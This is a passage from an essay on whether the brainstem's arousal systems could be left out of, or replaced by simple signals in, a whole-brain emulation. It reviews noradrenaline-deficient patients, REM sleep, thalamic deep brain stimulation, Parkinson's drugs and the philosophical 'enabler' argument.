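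They did have more trouble with a test of attention over time. People watch a rapid stream of letters and try to report two digits hidden in it, and they often miss the second if it comes a fifth to a third of a second after the first. At these intervals, accuracy for the second digit fell by an average of 17 percentage points in the healthy group and 34 in the four patients who took the test off the drug. Noradrenaline treatment made this drop significantly smaller in three of the four. This is consistent with the idea that a burst of noradrenaline briefly helps the cortex process an important event.

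In one test, participants had to remember letters while looking at either a neutral or a disturbing picture. Disturbing pictures slow people down, and researchers had expected this to depend on noradrenaline, because a drug that blocks some of its receptors reduces the effect. Yet on the trials where the effect normally appears, disturbing pictures slowed the four patients tested by 72 to 226 milliseconds when they were off their medication, compared with 80 to 299 milliseconds in the healthy group.

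The participants also rated how strongly they felt each of ten positive and ten negative moods, on a scale from 1 to 5. Off the drug, the patients' average for positive moods was 2.5, slightly below the healthy group's averages of 2.6 to 3.0. Their average for negative moods was 1.4 at the start of the session and 1.1 at the end, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 in the healthy group. Jepma notes that most known patients have no obvious psychiatric disorder. However, an earlier study found that droxidopa reduced social anxiety and low mood in two siblings with the condition, so the condition may have some effect on patients' feelings.

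It is hard to argue from this that noradrenaline is part of all feeling, because these people report moods and disturbing pictures distract them. But rating one's mood in a laboratory is a mild experience, and nobody in the study was terrified or in severe pain. The ratings also cannot show whether a patient's alarm at a slamming door feels the way it does to other people.

The patients also had a locus coeruleus. Noradrenaline cells make dopamine first and then convert it, so without the enzyme they probably store and release dopamine instead. Dopamine levels in the patients' blood were about three to fifty times the healthy group's average. If the same substitution happens in the brain, these cells may still have fired in bursts at the right moments and sent a chemical to the right places. The patients would then be evidence that one chemical can replace another in an otherwise intact signal,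 which is different from replacing the signal with a constant. Jepma points out that dopamine binds well to only some noradrenaline receptors, so the substitution would be imperfect.

Their brains had also developed without noradrenaline. Most of the patients had smaller brains than the healthy group, though with normal proportions of grey and white matter. They may also be unusual survivors, because in the first experiment on mice with the same defect, most died before birth and only 5% reached adulthood. Jepma suggests that the human patients may have genes that help them compensate. An emulation copied from an ordinary adult would have a cortex that developed with noradrenaline, so removing the signal would be more like the gene-editing experiment than this condition. The emulation could adapt only if its builder had included the slow changes in receptors and synapses by which a living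 brain adapts.

### REM sleep

The cells that release noradrenaline and serotonin are nearly silent in REM sleep, so every healthy person loses most of this signalling for part of each night. Yet people woken from REM sleep often describe vivid dreams, some of them joyful or frightening. The loss ends within minutes and does not require the brain to develop differently or recover from an injury. These dreams are therefore good evidence that the usual waking activity of the two systems is not necessary for experience, or even for strong feeling.

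According to *Neurophysiology of Sleep and Wakefulness*, the brainstem's acetylcholine cells are most active in waking and in REM sleep. The brainstem is therefore active during dreams, though with a different mix of nuclei than during the day. REM sleep supports the idea that an emulation could feel something with its noradrenaline and serotonin set close to zero, but not that it could do so without any contribution from the brainstem.

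The evidence is also split across species, since most single-cell recordings are from animals and all dream reports are from people. Some of the chemicals' effects outlast their release, but REM periods late in the night can last half an hour or more, which gives those effects a good deal of time to fade. Dreams differ from waking life in that people usually forget them quickly and seldom notice how strange they are. If low noradrenaline is part of the reason, an emulation with the same setting might have experiences but remember and judge them poorly.

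Nightmares are the most interesting case for affect. The dreamer is afraid while the locus coeruleus is almost silent, so either a surge of noradrenaline isn't part of what fear is, or fear in dreams differs from waking fear in some way that people don't mention when they describe it. The occasional bursts of activity in REM sleep might also matter, and averages over whole periods of sleep can't rule that out.

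### Does an isolated forebrain recover?

Bremer's cats showed how the forebrain behaves in the first days after it is disconnected from the brainstem. In the 1960s Jaime Villablanca and others kept such cats alive for longer. Grady and colleagues report that over the next month, some regained a daily rhythm and the irregular, desynchronised brain waves of waking. People who survive a coma caused by a stroke in the upper brainstem often follow a similar course.

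The forebrain can therefore produce a waking pattern in some other way. This doesn't show that the cortex can do so alone, because the cats still had a thalamus, a hypothalamus and a basal forebrain above the cut, including the orexin and histamine cells and the cells that supply the cortex with acetylcholine. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, animals recovered from coma after small strokes in the brainstem's arousal nuclei. As they recovered, connections strengthened between those nuclei and several deeper parts of the forebrain, including the nucleus basalis. Recovery after a stroke may therefore depend partly on what is left of the brainstem, which was disconnected from the forebrain in the cats with complete cuts.

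Human cortex seems to do much worse when it loses these deeper structures too. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting most or all of the cortex of one hemisphere from the thalamus, the brainstem and the other hemisphere, while leaving the tissue in place with its blood supply. In a 2025 study, Colombo and colleagues compared the brain waves of ten children before and after the operation. When the children were awake, the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, even months or years after surgery.

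The children could describe what they saw and felt, but only with the connected hemisphere, so their reports can't show whether the disconnected one had experiences. The slow waves make that seem unlikely, though the atropine results are a reason not to treat them as proof. The operation also removes nearly every input to the cortex, including sight, hearing and touch, and the cortex was already diseased before surgery. The persistent slow waves therefore can't be attributed to the loss of the arousal systems alone.

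An emulation of only the cortex would be more like the disconnected hemisphere than like Villablanca's cats, and its builder could not count on it to eventually wake up by itself. If the builder also modelled the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain, the emulation might recover a waking rhythm as the cats did, provided that the model included whatever slow changes allowed the cats to recover over weeks.

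## Has an artificial signal ever done their work?

Since the 1960s, surgeons have put electrodes into the brains of unresponsive patients, and some of those patients have later spoken, eaten or followed instructions. Meier (2023), in *Memories without Survival*, warns that these cases do not show that an artificial signal can do the brainstem's job, because stimulating an arousal system is different from replacing it. Electrical pulses alter the activity of a network, so they work only if the network is largely intact. Replacing the system would mean exchanging the whole structure for a substitute, and Meier concludes that nobody has done so.

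Hearing devices show how the distinction applies to electrodes. A hearing aid makes sounds louder for the sensory cells that survive in the inner ear. A cochlear implant replaces those cells by stimulating the auditory nerve directly, so it can work even when they have died. An electrode could likewise replace an arousal system if it delivered a signal beyond the point where that system had failed. Judging whether one has done so requires knowing how much of the subject's own system still worked and whether the artificial signal bypassed it.

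Most of the electrodes went into the thalamus, where the dorsal route from the brainstem ends. A signal there could replace missing brainstem input on that route, but it would not itself supply noradrenaline or serotonin to the cortex, or anything to the ventral route through the basal forebrain. Most of the patients were in a vegetative state, so their own arousal systems already kept them awake for part of the day, and their doctors were trying to restore awareness.

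### Two early patients

In 1969 Rolf Hassler and colleagues described a 26-year-old man who had been in a vegetative state for about five months after a head injury. *Electrical modulation of neuronal networks in brain-injured patients with disorders of consciousness* (Lemaire, Sontheimer and colleagues, 2014) recounts the case. Hassler's team stimulated the front of the left thalamus at 50 pulses a second and the right pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, at 8, in 15-minute sessions three or four times a day. The current made the man's eyelids and eyes move, and the effect lasted up to 20 seconds after the current stopped. Over 19 days he began to look at things with apparent purpose, move his left arm and leg, make unintelligible sounds and sometimes turn his head towards his relatives. Then the electrodes broke and the team removed them.

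Reviewers disagree about the result. Meier quotes Hassler's team as saying that the man's level of consciousness had "definitely improved". *Deep brain stimulation for the early treatment of the minimally conscious state* (Chudy, Deletis and colleagues, 2018) describes strong arousal but no substantial change in consciousness. Either way, he had cycles of sleep and waking before the operation, and Hassler's stated aim was to get undamaged neurons to resume activating the cortex, so by Meier's test this was stimulation. The signal came at set times regardless of what was happening around the patient, so it most resembles a scheduled setting, although it consisted of pulses at two sites rather than a chemical level.

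In 1979, Volker Sturm and colleagues described a patient who came closer to having part of the system replaced. An aneurysm had burst on the 68-year-old man's basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Surgeons clipped the aneurysm, but his midbrain and upper brainstem had lost their blood supply and he remained unresponsive. Three or four weeks later, Sturm's team put an electrode into each side of his thalamus. The right one had no effect. They aimed the left one at the front end of the reticular nucleus, which surrounds the thalamus, and ran it at 50 pulses a second for ten minutes in every hour.

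At 6 or 7 volts the man put out his tongue and lifted an arm and a leg in what looked like purposeful responses, and effects could last ten minutes after the current stopped. At 8 to 10 volts he briefly stopped breathing. Over the next four or seven weeks (accounts differ), he began to make verbal contact, sit in a chair, eat by mouth and have periods of sleep and waking. He later died, and an autopsy showed damage from the tegmentum up through the hypothalamus and thalamus to the striatum. The tip of the left electrode touched the inner front surface of the thalamus, at the reticular nucleus.

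This case is the nearest to replacement because much of the damage lay in the brainstem and the signal entered above it. If the stroke had silenced all the arousal nuclei, the electrode would have been giving the thalamus an input it no longer received from below. But the damage across the tegmentum may have spared some nuclei in the pons. The man might also have improved without treatment. People who survive a coma from an upper brainstem stroke often regain a waking rhythm over about a month, as Villablanca's cats did, and his treatment began a month after his stroke.

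The treatment schedule is another reason for doubt. Each hour included ten minutes of current and at most ten minutes of after-effect, so either he was responsive for no more than 20 minutes of the hour, or something else kept him awake the rest of the time. The movements within minutes of the current are better evidence than his recovery over weeks. They suggest that a crude signal could briefly make a man with a badly damaged brainstem more responsive. Like Hassler's, this signal most resembles a scheduled setting, but it acted at one site instead of two.

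### Eight of twenty-one

Two teams then treated enough patients to compare those who improved with those who didn't. Both targeted the centromedian-parafascicular complex, a pair of intralaminar nuclei towards the back of the thalamus. In Bordeaux, François Cohadon's team treated 25 vegetative patients, 23 of them with head injuries, and stimulated them from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Thirteen improved within two months and became able to communicate, though most remained severely disabled. Their average age was about 18, compared with 28 for the others. Some had started treatment only three months after their injury, when young people may still recover without it.

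In Tokyo, Takamitsu Yamamoto and colleagues followed 21 vegetative patients for over ten years. The team placed an electrode in the reticular formation of the midbrain in two patients and in the thalamus in the other 19. They began stimulation four to eight months after the injury, at 25 pulses a second. Eight patients left the vegetative state and could obey spoken commands, but seven of them remained bedridden.

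The 21 came from a group of 107 vegetative patients, and the 86 without electrodes had similar ages and types of injury. Lemaire and colleagues report a comparison within that group, limited to 16 patients whose brains still gave certain electrical responses to sound and touch. Of the ten with electrodes, eight recovered. Of the six without, none did. If the electrodes made no difference, the eight recoveries could have fallen among the 16 patients in 12,870 equally likely ways, and only 45 of those put all eight in the stimulated group:

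45 / 12,870 ≈ 0.0035

The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Selection is a more plausible explanation, because patients were not randomly assigned to receive electrodes. Doctors and families may have chosen surgery for the patients who seemed most likely to recover, and two patients with the same electrical responses can differ in many other ways.

These teams also found chemical changes that bear on Meier's distinction. In the Tokyo patients who improved, levels of a serotonin breakdown product and a dopamine breakdown product rose. In Bordeaux, Cohadon's team tested the cerebrospinal fluid of three patients and found that the serotonin product and an opioid, met-enkephalin, began to rise within hours after the current was switched on. The extra serotonin most likely came from the patients' own raphe nuclei. An emulation that delivered the same pulses to the thalamus but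 left out the raphe would therefore lose part of the effect that stimulation had in these patients.

### Switching the current on and off

A doctor can separate the effect of an electrode from gradual recovery by repeatedly turning it off. *Behavioural improvements with thalamic stimulation after severe traumatic brain injury* (Schiff, Giacino and colleagues, 2007) reports such a test in a 38-year-old man who had been minimally conscious for more than six years. He sometimes followed commands but could not communicate reliably. Scans showed that the language network on both sides of his brain was largely preserved, but his brain's overall metabolism was very low. Schiff and colleagues suspected that he had the necessary circuits but too little input to drive them.

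They put electrodes into the central thalamus on both sides and spent 18 weeks trying different settings. The man had spoken no intelligible words in 33 assessments over six months, but he produced some within days of the start of continuous stimulation. In the six-month main test, the current alternated between 30 days on and 30 days off, and neither the patient nor his assessors knew which period they were in. With the current on, at 100 pulses a second, he reached the top arousal score more often and was better at chewing, swallowing and completing actions such as bringing a cup to his mouth. His ability to name objects did not differ. Nor did his scores for communication and movement, probably because he was already near the top of those scales.

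To rule out slow recovery and the effects of his daily therapy, Schiff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each of the three measures that had improved. In simplified form it was

log(p / (1 − p)) = A + B × (days elapsed) + C × (recent stimulation)

where p is the chance of a high score on a given test. Gradual recovery would show up as a positive B, and an effect of the current as a positive C. Including C clearly improved the fit for all three measures, while including B made almost no difference. One patient cannot show how often the treatment works, but this is much better evidence that the current itself did something than any of the larger series provides.

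Schiff and colleagues wanted to approximate the normal role of the frontal cortex and brainstem, which adjust the firing of central thalamic cells to suit the effort a task requires. Their electrode ran at a fixed setting for 30 days at a time, and it still helped a man to speak and eat. This is encouraging for simple substitutes. However, his own brainstem still supplied the rest of the signal, including any part that varied with events, so the electrode may have needed only to raise the baseline.

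### Later patients

Chudy and colleagues in Zagreb screened 49 patients and stimulated one side of the thalamus in 14 of them, for 30 minutes every two hours during the day. Ten of the 14 were vegetative and four were minimally conscious. Three of the minimally conscious patients and one of the vegetative patients regained consciousness. Two of these four went on to walk, talk and live largely independently. Both had started treatment about two months after a cardiac arrest, and Chudy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely rule out spontaneous recovery.

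The immediate response to the current was much more consistent. All 14 patients showed arousal, with wide eyes, dilated pupils and a changed facial expression, and some also had a faster heartbeat. This reaction did not predict who would recover. An artificial signal could therefore reliably produce the outward signs of arousal, though most of these patients never showed awareness.

By 2022 the same hospital had treated 32 patients, including the original 14, and seven had improved. In *Deep brain stimulation in disorders of consciousness*, Chudy, Deletis and colleagues (2023) explain that they turned the current off at night to create a cycle of sleep and waking. This is the clearest example of a scheduled setting in a human brain. They also excluded anyone whose scans showed a stroke or bleeding in the brainstem, which was a sensible way to choose patients who might benefit but left out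 the people in whom an electrode would have had the most to replace.

Pooled results have made doctors more cautious. *Deep brain stimulation and spinal cord stimulation for chronic disorders of consciousness* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an analysis of 49 patients from seven centres. Seven patients recovered awareness, but all of them had received their electrodes within a year of the injury, when some people recover anyway. The investigators found that thalamic stimulation improved daytime awareness in the short term, but had too little evidence to say that it changed the natural course of recovery. In a second analysis, which overlapped with the first and covered 81 patients, the average gain on the Coma Recovery Scale was 2.15 points, less than the 3 points that doctors consider the smallest important change.

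One hospital's records look far more favourable. Consciousness improved within a year in 12 of 37 patients with electrodes (32%) and in 14 of 328 without them (4%). Again, patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the surgeons chose those with better prospects. Zhou and colleagues count 38 responders among 85 patients with electrodes in the centromedian-parafascicular complex, and note that nobody has yet run a large randomised trial. A double-blind trial is now comparing that target with the central lateral nucleus, which Schiff's team used. It should help surgeons choose between the two sites, but stimulating either one doesn't test what happens when the brainstem is missing.

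Surgeons seldom target the arousal nuclei themselves, because these lie close to the centres that control breathing and circulation. Zhou and colleagues found no attempt to treat a disorder of consciousness by stimulating the locus coeruleus or the parabrachial nucleus. A direct human test of replacement is also hard to imagine, because a patient who had lost every arousal nucleus would probably have lost the neighbouring vital centres too.

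### Waking anaesthetised animals

Spontaneous recovery is a much smaller problem in anaesthesia experiments, because the investigators can keep giving the drug. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated the central lateral thalamus of anaesthetised macaques. The animals showed signs of waking while still receiving the anaesthetic, and their cortex processed signals more as it does when they are awake. The effect depended on where the stimulation was applied and its frequency, and about 50 pulses a second worked best.

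In 2022, Jordy Tasserie and colleagues reported a similar result in macaques that they stimulated inside a scanner. As Liu and colleagues describe it, stimulating the central thalamus restored arousal and increased activity in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. The resting brain again moved through a wide range of activity patterns, as it does in conscious animals. Some cortical regions again responded to a single odd tone, and others to a break in a longer pattern of sounds. Stimulating a control site in the ventrolateral thalamus had none of these effects.

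Electricity can therefore restore several measurable features of a conscious brain within moments, as well as open the eyes. This is still stimulation by Meier's test, because an anaesthetised macaque has a complete set of arousal nuclei, which the drug has only suppressed, and a signal can travel from the thalamus back to them through the cortex and basal ganglia. The pulses had a fixed setting and went to one site. The failure at the control site shows that the site matters, but it isn't evidence against a brain-wide signal, which would also reach the central thalamus.

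Researchers have also woken animals by stimulating an arousal nucleus directly. According to MIT's Picower Institute, Emery Brown and colleagues roused anaesthetised mice in 2016 by using light to activate dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area. This shows that activating these cells can rouse an animal, but the experiment relied on the cells rather than replacing them.

In 2018, Dinesh Pal and colleagues came closer to replacing a chemical signal. They anaesthetised rats with sevoflurane and then delivered carbachol, a drug that acts on acetylcholine receptors, into the prefrontal cortex. The rats behaved as if awake while still breathing the anaesthetic. Carbachol in the parietal cortex did not wake them. Noradrenaline in either region activated the brain waves but did not wake the rats.

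The investigators bypassed the basal forebrain, the cortex's normal source of acetylcholine, by putting a substitute, carbachol, directly into the prefrontal cortex. This fixed signal, which had no bursts and did not respond to events, was apparently enough to restore waking behaviour even though it was confined to one region. But the prefrontal cortex has strong connections to the arousal nuclei, so the carbachol may have woken the rats by activating their own brainstems. Testing this would require repeating the experiment in rats that had lost those nuclei. The comparison with noradrenaline is one more reason not to merge the chemicals into a single value or judge an emulation by its brain waves.

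### Drugs in place of transmitters

Millions of people already take a drug to replace a missing neuromodulator. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine cells die in the substantia nigra, a midbrain nucleus next to the ventral tegmental area, and movement becomes slow and stiff. Dopamine cannot pass from the blood into the brain, but the drug levodopa can, and enzymes there turn it into dopamine. Many patients move much better on levodopa for years.

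Levodopa pills act on the whole brain on a fixed schedule, yet they work well, partly because in the early years of Parkinson's disease the surviving dopamine cells take up the drug, convert it to dopamine, and store it until they fire. The patient's own cells therefore still control much of the timing. As more of them die, each dose tends to wear off sooner, and many patients develop involuntary movements when the level of the drug in the brain is high. Other changes in the disease contribute to this, but the pattern is what we would expect if a crude signal worked best while a more precise system was still shaping it.

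Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, act directly on dopamine receptors and don't need surviving cells to convert or release them, so they are closer to true replacement. They improve movement too, but some people who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In a survey of 3,090 patients published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010, about 17% of those taking an agonist had at least one of these problems, compared with about 7% of those not taking one.

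One explanation is that the disease damages the dopamine supply to some regions more than others, while the drug reaches them all. Suppose dopamine signalling has fallen to 30% of normal in a region that controls movement, but only to 80% in a region that handles reward. A drug that adds 60 percentage points to both brings them to 90% and 140%. The patient walks better but wants some things far too much. A lower dose would protect the reward region but leave the patient stiff. No single increase is right for both regions, so only a stand-in that can vary by region could avoid the problem.

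Droxidopa, which treats people born unable to make noradrenaline, seems to work more like levodopa than like an agonist. The cells of their locus coeruleus have the enzyme that turns droxidopa into noradrenaline, and can probably store the noradrenaline and release it in bursts. The drug's success in relieving their symptoms is therefore evidence that a pill can supply the missing chemical, but not that it can replace the locus coeruleus.

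Doctors have also tried dopamine drugs in disorders of consciousness. Zhou and colleagues describe scans showing that some minimally conscious patients had lost much of their dopamine supply, with greater losses in those who scored lower on the Coma Recovery Scale. Amantadine, which raises dopamine signalling indirectly, is the only drug for these conditions supported by high-quality trials, and those trials covered only people with head injuries. It speeds up their recovery but usually does not restore full consciousness. If a dopamine shortage were the main problem, a general increase should have helped more, unless it also matters when and where the dopamine arrives.

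### What the patients felt

Most of the recent studies use the Coma Recovery Scale, which has sections for hearing, vision, movement, mouth movements and speech, communication, and arousal, but none for whether a patient is content or distressed. Chudy's team saw an arousal reaction, with wide eyes and dilated pupils, that could accompany alarm as easily as interest. Most of the patients could not say which they felt, if they felt anything.

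There are a few hints that one has. *Clinical and neurophysiological effects of central thalamic deep brain stimulation* describes a minimally conscious woman who, during stimulation, smiled at her father and followed him with her eyes. This lasted only minutes, and the clinical assessor could not reproduce it. *Deep brain stimulation of the central thalamus restores arousal and motivation* (Arnts, Tewarie and colleagues, 2024) reports on a patient with akinetic mutism, a condition in which someone is awake but hardly moves or speaks. Motivation is closer to affect than wakefulness is, since people usually act because they want or fear something. But someone may also move more because moving has become easier.

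A partial recovery could make a patient's life worse. Liu and colleagues cite a review of 78 patients that raised the concern that stimulation might make people more aware of their disabilities without improving their wellbeing. An emulation with a crude substitute for these systems might similarly be awake enough to notice that something was wrong but unable to do much about it.

People with Parkinson's disease are much more informative, because they can describe how a drug affects their moods and desires. Their compulsions show that the wrong amount of a neuromodulator can change what a person wants while leaving them awake and able to talk. But these patients have lost only part of one system, and the rest of their brainstem still responds to sudden noises. No artificial signal replaced all the arousal systems at once in any of these human or animal cases.

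## Do these systems only switch the cortex on?

Nobody has yet replaced all of a living brain's arousal systems, so the case for leaving them out of an emulation rests on an argument about what they contribute. Many neuroscientists and philosophers think the cortex and perhaps the thalamus produce everything a person sees, thinks and feels, and the brainstem only keeps them in a condition to do so. If they are right, an emulation could keep the cortex in that condition by other means without losing anything that matters to experience.

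### A switch and an enabler

The philosopher McMahan (1995) states this view very clearly in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, which asks how much of a brain must survive for its mind to survive. People with a damaged reticular formation are an awkward case because they may be in an irreversible coma although their cerebral hemispheres are intact. McMahan compares the reticular formation to an on-off switch. Consciousness is impossible without it, but when it works it "does not appear to affect or contribute to the contents of the mind". He places the mind in certain areas of the hemispheres and treats the reticular formation as a system that supports them but contains no part of the mind.

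McMahan also distinguishes two ways a coma can be irreversible. If the hemispheres are gone, nothing could revive the same mind, even in principle. If only the reticular formation has failed, the obstacle is practical, since surgeons do not know how to heal it or replace it with transplanted tissue or a machine. His account therefore allows for a mechanical substitute that would wake the same mind.

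The neuroscientist Christof Koch holds a similar view. In a 2004 book quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019), he calls the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" of consciousness "but not content-providers". *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) lists several of these nuclei as enabling factors, along with a beating heart and the release of acetylcholine in the cortex and thalamus. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021) likewise compares brainstem arousal to the brain's blood supply.

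There are good reasons to think that these systems only switch the cortex on. Damage to one part of the cortex can take away a particular kind of content, such as the ability to recognise faces, while damage to the upper brainstem tends to take away all content at once. The locus coeruleus also looks badly suited to representing a scene, because it has only a few tens of thousands of cells and their fibres branch widely. *The role of the locus coeruleus in eye movements* (Acar and Smith, 2026) reports recordings from single cells there while monkeys watched for a change in a visual display and reported it by moving their eyes. Most of the cells fired around the time of the eye movement, and only a small fraction responded to the images. The burst at the eye movement was much the same whether the choice was right or wrong and whether the change was easy or hard to see, so cells that fire this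 way carry very little information about what the monkey is looking at.

### What two theories of consciousness imply

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections make it available to all of them. Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated this process in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. Their network has four levels of cortical areas, each with its own piece of thalamus, and can represent two competing stimuli. A single current that makes the neurons more excitable replaces all the ascending arousal systems.

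A brief stimulus sends a wave of activity up through the levels. If the stimulus is long enough, the higher areas send activity back down, and the whole network sustains a pattern for 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that may have lasted only a few. Dehaene and Changeux call this "ignition" and propose that this is how a stimulus reaches consciousness. The weaker the arousal current, the longer the stimulus must last. At 1.0 microamperes per square centimetre, 5 milliseconds can be enough. At 0.8 the stimulus needs about 15 milliseconds, and at 0.6 it needs more than 30. At still lower strengths, even a long and intense stimulus never causes ignition.

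In Dehaene and Changeux's small network, the workspace can ignite with one constant number in place of the brainstem. Ignition is the central event in their theory, though they do not claim that the network is conscious. If the theory is right, the arousal nuclei matter because they allow the workspace to ignite, and anything else that allowed this would work in their place.

Integrated information theory, which Tononi and Koch defend, identifies experience with the way a physical system's parts constrain one another's past and future states. In the brain, the system that has the experience is the set of neurons that scores highest on the theory's measure of integration. Nobody can calculate that measure for a human brain, so when Tononi and Koch class the brainstem nuclei as enabling factors, they rely on the effects of brain damage rather than on a result from the theory.

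Tononi and Koch conclude from the theory that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. If they are right, modelling the brainstem more carefully would not give an emulation on such a computer experience. Replacing the brainstem with simplified signals would affect experience only on hardware whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do.

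The agreement between the two theories about the brainstem is weaker evidence than it looks, because both start from the same assumption. Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, point out that both keep an older division of labour, in which the brainstem supplies arousal and the cortex supplies content. Solms argues that researchers adopted this division to save a theory after Moruzzi and Magoun's work contradicted the idea that sensory signals keep the cortex awake. Researchers still placed the contents of consciousness in the cortex, but now gave the brainstem the job of setting the level of consciousness. The division could still be correct, and patients who are awake but apparently unaware later gave doctors a separate reason to use it.

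### The argument in steps

The reasoning from "enabler" to "replaceable" has four premises:

1. The arousal nuclei must be active for a person to have experiences.
2. They do not fix the contents of those experiences.
3. Whatever does not fix the contents of an experience is only an enabling condition for it.
4. An enabling condition can be met by other means.

It follows that a stand-in could replace the nuclei without any loss of experience.

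The first premise is roughly true of the nuclei as a group, but less clearly of any one of them. The main difficulty is that people dream in both REM and non-REM sleep. Berlucchi and Marzi cite estimates that people dream for about half of non-REM sleep. In mice, the basal forebrain's acetylcholine cells are nearly silent during non-REM sleep. This hardly weakens the argument, because nuclei that a mind could do without would be even easier to replace.

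The brainstem's breathing centre provides a good example of the fourth premise. McMahan mentions people with damage to this centre whose thinking is unimpaired. A ventilator with a few settings does the centre's work, and nobody supposes that these people's minds are missing a part. But the ventilator has to deliver enough air. Likewise, "other means" can only include means that supply what the cortex needs, and the word "switch" makes that sound like very little.

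### Noradrenaline and seeing

Experiments on vision are evidence against the second premise. In *Noradrenaline Modulates Visual Perception and Late Visually Evoked Activity*, Gelbard-Sagiv, Magidov and colleagues (2018) gave healthy volunteers clonidine, which reduces noradrenaline signalling, and reboxetine, which increases it, in double-blind, placebo-controlled experiments. Reboxetine made the volunteers better at detecting visual stimuli and telling them apart, and they rated the stimuli as more visible, while clonidine had the opposite effects.

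A drug could also make people report more stimuli just by making them readier to say yes. Psychologists separate the two possibilities with a pair of measures:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the proportion of real stimuli that someone reports, F is the proportion of blank trials on which they report one, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a volunteer reports a flash on 69% of the trials with a faint flash and 31% of the blank trials. Her sensitivity is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and her bias is 0. If a drug only makes her more willing to say yes, those figures might rise to 84% and 50%. Her sensitivity is still 1, but her bias is now −0.5. If the drug improves her vision instead, the figures might be 84% and 16%, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0.

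Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues found that noradrenaline changed people's sensitivity but not their bias, so it affected how well they saw. Low noradrenaline also delayed parts of the brain's electrical response that occur about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, and activity in the higher visual areas varied with noradrenaline signalling.

This leaves open whether noradrenaline affects conscious vision in particular or all visual processing. Karampela, Fontan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Noradrenergic activity as a key target in modulating consciousness* by showing people a grey disc in one quarter of a display. On some trials, they showed the disc to one eye and changing patterns to the other, which kept most people from seeing the disc. Twenty-five people did the task under two doses of dexmedetomidine, a sedative that makes the locus coeruleus fire less, and 31 others did it rested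 and after a night without sleep. Karampela and colleagues compared the visual cortex's responses to discs on the left and on the right. The higher dose of the sedative and the loss of sleep both changed the balance between these responses for discs that people saw clearly, but neither had a detectable effect for discs they did not see.

The result fits a special link between noradrenaline and conscious vision only imperfectly. The sedative and the sleepless night shifted the balance in opposite directions. Responses to the unseen discs were already weak, so a small change in them could easily have been missed. People located the visible discs almost perfectly in every condition, so there is no sign that what they saw was different.

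Arousal signals also seem to track shifts in people's awareness of their own minds. Munn and colleagues analysed data from 14 experienced meditators who lay in a scanner, attended to their breathing, and pressed a button whenever they noticed that their attention had wandered. Activity in the locus coeruleus, measured relative to the nucleus basalis, peaked about four seconds before the button press and was low again two to four seconds after it. Changes in blood flow lag behind the neural activity that causes them, so the locus coeruleus probably became active even earlier. The peak is therefore hard to explain as a side effect of pressing the button.

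The role of the locus coeruleus is less clear. The measure is the difference between its activity and that of the nucleus basalis, so a fall in nucleus basalis activity could have contributed to the peak. Munn and colleagues also say that the signal probably includes activity from neighbouring arousal nuclei. A surge of noradrenaline may help someone notice that their mind has wandered, or the noticing may begin in the cortex and trigger the surge.

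### How a defender can reply

Someone who holds the enabling view can accept all of these findings. Glasses can dramatically change what their wearer sees without being part of her visual experience. They do this by changing the light that reaches her eyes, and contact lenses would do just as well. The locus coeruleus could affect vision in a similar way, by changing how the cortex responds to its other inputs. Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues describe noradrenaline's role in awareness as "enabling".

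*Noradrenaline modulates neuronal and perceptual visual detectability via β-adrenergic receptor* (2021) gives this reply some support. The researchers put propranolol, which blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor, directly onto the visual cortex of rats during a detection task. The rats performed better. Cells in the visual cortex became quieter between stimuli and responded more strongly to them. The researchers had changed what noradrenaline did in the cortex without interfering directly with the nucleus that released it, and that was enough to change detection. (The direction of the effect is a warning against simple dials, since blocking this receptor helped the rats while reducing noradrenaline signalling made people's vision worse.)

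The defender can also distinguish between letting a content into experience and determining which content it is. In Dehaene and Changeux's network, the arousal current affects whether a stimulus causes ignition, but the current is the same for both stimuli, so it carries no information about which one is present. Noradrenaline may likewise make a faint red door visible without contributing to its looking red. The second premise then becomes the weaker claim that the nuclei affect the contents of experience only by changing how the forebrain processes them.

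I think this reply works for vision, but it weakens the rest of the argument. The defender has accepted that glasses and noradrenaline can help determine what someone sees without being part of the seeing. If so, influencing content is not what makes something a constituent. It is then unclear why something that doesn't influence content should be a mere enabling condition, as the third premise requires.

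### Alertness and mood

The third premise is least plausible for the overall character of an experience. Someone may hear the same song half asleep on a train and again wide awake at home. The two experiences differ, even though she hears the same notes both times. An anxious mood can likewise affect a whole afternoon without being about anything in it. Alertness and mood seem to be part of what such experiences are like, even though they are not objects of perception or thought.

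According to *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2019), David Chalmers distinguishes between being conscious at all, having an overall background state of consciousness, and having particular contents of consciousness, such as seeing a face. The background state and the sight of the face might correspond to different brain activity. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) goes further and treats basic arousal as its own kind of consciousness, which arises outside the cortex. Theories that place feeling in the brainstem make a similar claim.

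Bachmann and Hudetz (2014), in *It is time to combine the two main traditions*, suggest the formula C = L × D, where C is consciousness, L is the level of activity and D is the "data", or content. If either factor is zero, there is no experience. On this view, L can be part of the experience rather than merely a condition that enables it, just as width is a factor in a rectangle's area. But L describes how active the content-carrying mechanisms are, and a separate mechanism regulates that level. The formula can therefore include the level in the experience without including its regulator.

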